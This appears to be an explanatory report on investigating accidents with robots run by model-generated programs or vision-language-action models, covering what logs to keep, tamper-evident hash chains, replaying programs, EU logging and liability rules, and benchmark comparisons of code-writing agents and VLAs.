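*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of such a box. Volunteers, one wearing a powered exoskeleton, acted out two incidents in a warehouse, and two investigators who didn't know the script had to work out what had happened. The box was designed to record 12 values once a second. When the wearer fell, all the values dropped to zero, which clearly showed that the exoskeleton had lost power. In an earlier scuffle, the wearer might have pushed a colleague. The data showed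 no arm movement at the time, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log, so the investigators had little confidence in their finding.

Many robots already have a recorder. The widely used robot software Robot Operating System (ROS) includes rosbag, a tool that stores timestamped data from a robot's missions (Chen, Albonico and Malavolta, 2023, *Automatic Extraction of Time-windowed ROS Computation Graphs from ROS Bag Files*). ROS 2 has a successor to rosbag. These tools mainly capture messages between separate programs, so they don't record a function call within one Python program unless the builders also publish it as a message.

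*Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) warns that too much logging can slow a system down, while too little gives an incomplete account of its behaviour.

Some evidence exists only in the computer's working memory. Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues (2018), in *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System*, present a tool that recovers it from robots running ROS. They used it to detect an attack in which someone had unregistered one of the robot's software components from outside. In an agentic loop, a variable such as `mug` may also exist only in memory, so switching the robot off after an accident could erase it.

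### What the log has to contain

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, includes accident investigators among the groups whose needs it covers. The mug accident gives a more specific list for generated programs:

| Record | What an investigator can't settle without it |
|---|---|
| program text and its hash | whether this is the program that ran |
| prompt | where the `0.4` might have come from |
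| versions of the language model, primitives and detectors | whether a test today uses the same `find` |
| every call with its arguments and returned value | which lines ran, and with what information |
| planner's picture, map and path | whether the path was bad or the laptop moved |
| controller commands and joint states | whether the arm followed the path |
| safety stops and speed limits | whether the arm really moved at 0.4 metres per second |
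| synchronised clocks | whether the push came before or after the picture |
| every revision in an agentic loop, with the output that led to it | which program was running, and which old values it still used |

In an agentic loop, the log should contain each request exactly as the software sent it, because a transcript of the conversation is an incomplete record of the prompts and can differ from what the model received. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the files left behind by OpenClaw, an AI assistant that acts on a user's computer. OpenClaw stores each tool call with its result, but not the full context that the model received before making the call. In CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues include pictures from only the two most recent rounds of observation in each request, and their software condenses older exchanges when the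 context is nearly full.

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has edited the log. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes a log in which each record's hash also covers the previous record's hash, so changing an old record breaks the chain. On data from 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot, the software detected all 412 corruptions that Li introduced, and the chain added less than 2% to the log's size.

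The prototype is too slow for a stream of joint states. It checks the whole log before it adds a record, so writing 500 records one at a time took 52 seconds. Someone who can replace the entire log can also calculate a new, consistent chain. To detect this, the site has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. A hash chain also can't reveal events that the software never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar system for software agents, explicitly excludes completeness from the system's guarantees.

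### Rerunning the model and replaying the program

If the investigator sends the original prompt to the language model again, the model may write a program with a different value, such as `speed=0.3`. This difference wouldn't show that the stored program is a forgery. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control and still couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically each time. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file. They attribute such differences to the model's random sampling, small changes in its context, and outside services whose responses vary. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the investigation.

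The stored program is easier to reproduce. The investigator replaces each primitive with a function that returns the recorded value:

```python
def near(place):
    return log.next_result("near", place)
```

The robot doesn't move during this replay. Given the same values, the mug program makes the same calls in the same order. If a call doesn't match the next entry in the log, either the program text isn't the version that ran or the log is missing an input. For other programs, the missing input could be the time, a random number, or code from a language model that the program called while running.

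Li replayed stored updates to a description of the robot's surroundings, and in all 103 runs the final description exactly matched the original. The replay reproduces only the description, not the robot's physical movement.

For the same reason, a replay can't show what would have happened at 0.25 metres per second. The arm would have been in a different place after the first second, so the recorded values would no longer apply. Finding out takes a simulator, or a calculation like the one in which the arm ended up 7 centimetres short.

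### The same accident with a VLA

Suppose a VLA had been carrying the mug instead, executing 0.8 seconds of motion from each picture. The arm could have hit the laptop in the same way. The investigator could use the pictures, action chunks, joint states and room video to rule out a controller fault and see the push, and could calculate the commanded speed from the chunk. For this accident, the program's log would have little advantage over those records.

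The difference is greater when the arm hits the laptop even though nobody has touched it. Investigators can tell from the planner's log whether the software had the wrong position for the laptop or planned a path through it. A VLA normally outputs neither a position for the laptop nor a separate path, so they can't tell from its log which of these errors caused the collision.

The investigator can still rerun the network with its stored weights and inputs, including the starting noise, and should get nearly the same chunk again. The investigator can then erase the laptop from the camera image and rerun it. If the motion stays the same, the laptop probably didn't influence it, but the test doesn't explain why. The detector behind `find` may need the same kind of test, but there the investigator at least knows which output was wrong.

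### Duties to log and disclose in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 includes duties to keep records. The older Machinery Directive remains in force until 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. As adopted in 2023, the new regulation requires machinery to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. Manufacturers must also make two kinds of log possible:

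- a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software, for five years after each upload
- for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, for one year after collection

These duties are poorly suited to the mug accident. The one-year record would cover a speed limiter or a system that stops the arm near people, but probably not `find("mug")` or the language model. It is unclear whether each newly generated program counts as a change to the machine's software. Both logs serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the duties give the laptop's owner no right to see the logs.

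The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but a 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, moves machinery to a different section of the Act's list of product laws. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*, this in practice excludes machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI, including automatic logging. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and was to enter into force three days later.

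The amendment also clarifies that, under the AI Act, an AI system intended solely for automation or convenience does not have a safety function. A language model that writes programs for a robot to handle mugs would probably count as such a system.

The Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 is more useful to the laptop's owner. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who brings a plausible claim for damages can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for work, as a business's laptop might be. The manufacturer also only has to disclose evidence it has. If the robot kept running and overwrote its log after 13 minutes, the manufacturer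 may have no record of the accident.

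## Whether vision-language-action models are replacing generated programs

Many of the robots that companies are now deploying run a VLA instead of a generated program, so their accident logs can't include such a program. Whether VLAs are replacing generated programs depends on whether you compare the attention they get, their benchmark results or the number of robots using them.

### Attention and investment

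VLAs get most of the attention. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the approach Google introduced with RT-2 in 2023 quickly became an industry standard, and most robots from the boom that followed run models with the same basic architecture. In *MAESTRO*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), who favor code, also call training on ever more robot data the "dominant route" to general-purpose robots.

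Researchers have continued to work on generated programs. CaP-X and MAESTRO both appeared at major conferences in 2026. NVIDIA has worked on both VLAs and generated programs. It published the VLA GR00T N1.5 in 2025, and several of the CaP-X researchers work there.

Investment is a poor measure of how widely VLA models are used. In October 2026, the VLA company Physical Intelligence was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion but had no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

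### What the commercial systems emit

Google DeepMind's current system has two layers. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a reasoning model and two VLAs, one of them small enough to run on the robot itself. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the reasoning model makes a plan, calls functions the user has defined and hands the movement to a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next VLA on 10 November, and the division of labour stayed the same.

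Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its service in October. Customers upload data from their own robots, and the company trains a model on it and runs that model on its own computers, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). The robot sends camera images and probably receives a list of actions, which is how Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal for the industry* describes such services. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has so far talked only of selling its hardware and software together, so another manufacturer can't connect its own robot to Figure's model and record the output.

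| System | Readable layer | What produces the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 | a plan, function calls, instructions for the VLA | a VLA |
| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | optional subtasks in words | a VLA |
| CaP-Agent0 | Python programs | motion planner and controller |
| MAESTRO | Python programs | motion planner and controller, or the VLA π0.5 |

Hosted models make accident investigations harder because the weights an investigator needs for a rerun are on the provider's servers. Physical Intelligence says it can update its models rapidly. A customer can save every image and action, but after an update, a rerun is possible only if the provider has kept the old version. An owner who keeps a copy of the small VLA described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) avoids this dependence, but only selected testers have the model so far.

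### Robots at work

Humanoid robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 assembled car components at several Mercedes-Benz factories in Europe with a 96% success rate, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. A DeepMind director quoted in the article expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. In *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, Nakamura (2026) describes two companies that use Physical Intelligence's models. Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundry in San Francisco, and Ultra's robots pack warehouse orders. All of these accounts rely on what the companies report.

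The reported results for CaP-X, MAESTRO and similar systems come from simulators and laboratories. VLAs are therefore ahead in deployment, but they probably haven't displaced many generated programs, because factories had few of them. A VLA on an assembly line more likely replaces a person or a program that an engineer wrote.

### Moved objects and changed instructions

LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark, allows a direct comparison. It takes tasks such as putting a moka pot on a stove and changes them in one of two ways. Either objects swap places, or the instruction names a different object in the scene, such as a frying pan. Fu and colleagues ran CaP-Agent0 and three VLAs on 30 of these tasks. OpenVLA and π0 scored 0.00 throughout. The other two had these success rates:

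| Group of tasks | Change | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| object | objects moved | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| goal | objects moved | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| spatial | objects moved | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| object | new instruction | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| goal | new instruction | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| spatial | new instruction | 0.01 | 0.14 |

π0.5 did better in two of three groups when objects were moved, but it almost never succeeded when the instructions were new. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its training on different instructions. A generated program can handle a new name more easily, because the language model can write `find("frying pan")` as readily as `find("moka pot")`.

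All these rates are low. Even in its best group, CaP-Agent0 failed in about three out of four trials. The comparison is also becoming dated, because Physical Intelligence has since released π0.7, and RHO's repository of model-written code later did much better than CaP-Agent0 on similar tasks.

### Eight tasks on a physical arm

MAESTRO makes the strongest claim for programs outside simulation. It uses an agentic loop like the one in CaP-X. The model writes a program for each step of the task and sees the new camera images itself. Its programs can call tools that outline objects, measure depth, choose grasps, plan paths around obstacles and calculate rotations.

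Shi and colleagues compared MAESTRO with π0, π0.5 and a simpler code-writing agent modelled on one from Google. Each method had five trials on each of eight tabletop tasks, four of them with changes to the objects, their positions, the surroundings and the wording of the instructions. Human reviewers scored progress from 0 to 100. MAESTRO, which could not call a VLA in this test, had the highest average on six tasks. When the robot had to turn a cube so that a particular face pointed up, MAESTRO scored 88, π0.5 30 and π0 23. π0.5 did better than MAESTRO at folding a towel and hanging a mug on a holder.

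Five trials per task is a small sample. The paper also calls the comparison "selected", so there may have been other trials. In the abstract for the Conference on Robot Learning, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) call MAESTRO "the first competitive modular generalist policy". The full paper claims only that MAESTRO matches or surpasses the VLAs in the test.

Adding the tools alone made little difference. On three of the tasks, average progress was 32% for the simpler agent, 33% with the added tools, and 77% with both the tools and MAESTRO's harness. The harness combines long chains of tool calls into single functions, includes advice for the model on when to use them, and draws the results onto the camera image so that the model can check them. Engineers wrote the harness, so a reviewer can examine it once, before any task.

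MAESTRO can also improve its programs between trials, and a reviewer can read what changed each time, whereas further training of a VLA changes its weights. The researchers picked out a single case to show this. In its worst first attempt at opening a cabinet, MAESTRO pulled the handle in a straight line and the door stayed shut. The next program estimated where the hinge was and pulled along an arc, and the two after that gripped the handle more securely. Progress rose from 35% to 70%, 85% and finally 100%.

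### A language model that moves the robot itself

Generated programs also compete with general-purpose models, which can send movements to the robot a few at a time without writing a program or being trained on robot data as a VLA is. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let eight coding agents choose among controlling a simulated robot directly, writing a program and training a policy. The exam contains 1,156 tasks on 47 robots, and the results cover 456 hard tasks.

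GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25% and Gemini 4 Argon 24% when they had only the robot's sensors and, by default, no restarts. These rates are low partly because the researchers had dropped most tasks that a smaller GPT-6 model could solve. Astra solved 77% of a set of 391 of the tasks when it had full access to the simulator and unlimited restarts, but 30% of the same set under the normal conditions.

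The agents' choice of method depended on the conditions:

| Conditions | Most common method | Share of sampled attempts |
|---|---|---|
| sensors only, simulation waits while the model thinks | direct control | 61% |
| full access to the simulator | programs | 82% |
| sensors only, simulation keeps running | programs | 97% |

When the simulation keeps running while the model thinks, as events in a real kitchen would, a program has an advantage because its loop can keep controlling the robot. But even with programs, Astra solved fewer tasks under this condition. Of the 54 tasks that came in both versions, it solved 23 when the simulation paused for the model and 17 when it kept running.

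Direct control has much the same drawback for an auditor as a VLA, because nobody can read the later movements in advance. Stronger models may also rely less on named tools. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *RLE-BENCH* that adding a detector and a grasp planner helped most models but gave Astra little benefit. If builders leave out the detector, the log may no longer show where the software located the mug.

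The exam is limited because each agent had one attempt per test, another model labelled the methods, and the researchers didn't test any VLAs for comparison.

### Speed and training data

The case for VLAs is stronger when a robot must react quickly or keep adjusting to contact. π0 computes up to a second of motion in 73 milliseconds. In CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues measured a median of 477 seconds per attempt for the fastest configuration, GPT-6 Astra, including the wait for the model provider's servers. Claude Opus 5 took about 20 minutes with the benchmark's own harness.

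Much of this delay comes from calling the model repeatedly. A finished program can run quickly, and RHO's repository needs no new code during a task. But good code for fast or delicate movements is hard to write. One of the exam's tasks is a soccer match in which the agent controls every joint of two humanoid robots. In one version, agents had a graphics processor, software for reinforcement learning and an example of how to train. Most trained a policy, and 4 of 20 attempts won, all with trained policies. In the other version, agents wrote the walking movements by hand, and none of 20 attempts won. Wang and colleagues caution that the two versions differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the value of training.

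Tasks that involve contact are difficult for VLAs too. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports Google's own figures for Gemini Robotics 2. Using a humanoid's five-fingered hands, the model unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of trials but screwed in a bulb in only 36%. With a pair of robot arms, it succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertions. CaP-Agent0 never got a peg into its hole in simulation, although the tasks weren't the same.

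Generated programs need less robot data than vision-language-action models. OpenVLA's training used 970,000 recorded robot movements, while MAESTRO and CaP-Agent0 need no new demonstrations, although they call detectors and grasp models that developers had to train. The gap may be narrowing. Google says a few hours of training can adapt its model to a new two-armed robot. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) repeats the company's claim that π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms, although its folding demonstrations came only from much smaller arms.

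A model that writes programs can also improve through practice. Fu and colleagues report that CaP-RL, the practice in simulation that made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B better at stacking cubes, also raised its success at lifting a cube with a physical arm from 24% to 84% over 25 trials. A program written by an expert reached 92%. During practice, the model received the objects' true positions so that detection errors could not penalise correct programs. The improvement carried over to the physical arm because the model's programs call the same functions there. The training changes the model's weights, but each new program is still text that a reviewer can check.

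### What stays readable when a program calls a VLA

The two designs also work together. MAESTRO can call π0.5 for short tasks such as picking something up. For the mug, its code might look like this (the arguments and `holding` are invented):

```python
execute_with_pi05("pick up the mug")
if not holding("mug"):
    grasp = get_grasp_pose("mug")
    plan_grasp(grasp)
```

π0.5 gives no signal when it has finished. MAESTRO therefore has a second model examine the camera image about twice a second and answer a yes-or-no question about whether the task is complete. A "yes" stops the VLA. When the robot had to clear a table, adding π0.5 raised average progress from 89% to 94% and made the work 2.3 times as fast.

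| Decision | Where an auditor can find it |
|---|---|
| whether to use the VLA | program text |
| what to tell the VLA | program text |
| what to try if the grasp fails | program text, or a later program |
| when to stop the VLA | the second model's answers, if the site logs them |
| where the VLA grips and which way it moves | only in the motion itself |

The second model cannot replace a safety check, because a hand moving at 0.4 metres per second travels 20 centimetres between the model's answers. Checking whether the robot has picked up the mug also does not detect that an arm is passing over the laptop, so the software would not stop the arm.

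MAESTRO's judgments also need checking. Shi and colleagues had people review 372 of its decisions about whether a step had worked. Its reports of success were correct 85% of the time. If errors are independent, three such reports would all be correct only 61% of the time.

Switching back to the planner doesn't guarantee that the robot follows the laptop rule either. MAESTRO's planner checks the arm for collisions but not the object it is holding, so the mug could hit the laptop's open screen even if the arm doesn't.

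In Google's system, a person can read only the plan, the function calls and the instructions for the VLA. The reasoning model can plan the next step while the robot is carrying out the current one, so a person can't approve the whole plan in advance. The model also estimates when an action should end. In Google's tests, its estimates were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A hand moving at 0.4 metres per second travels 38 centimetres in that time.

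How well a robot resists dangerous requests depends heavily on the model in its reasoning layer. UA.News reports that on Google's set of 1,500 prompts designed to make a robot do something dangerous, the safety rate was 73.5% with the July model and 98.8% when Gemini 4 Argon replaced it.

A site could use the function calls to keep more of the mug task in code. Its engineers could write a function that carries the mug to the sink at 0.25 metres per second along a fixed route around the laptop, and let the reasoning model call it. The VLA would then control only the grasp and the placement. Those parts would still depend on how well the VLA follows its instructions. A log entry such as "put the frying pan on the stove" records the instruction sent to the VLA, but on LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 rarely carried out new instructions like that one.

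A hybrid can also lose its readable program over time. Shi and colleagues want to turn behaviours that MAESTRO repeats often into trained policies that run faster, and they have already used ten of its runs to start collecting robot data automatically. If a company did this with the mug task, a reviewer could still read the program that supplied the training examples, but the trained policy would move the mug.
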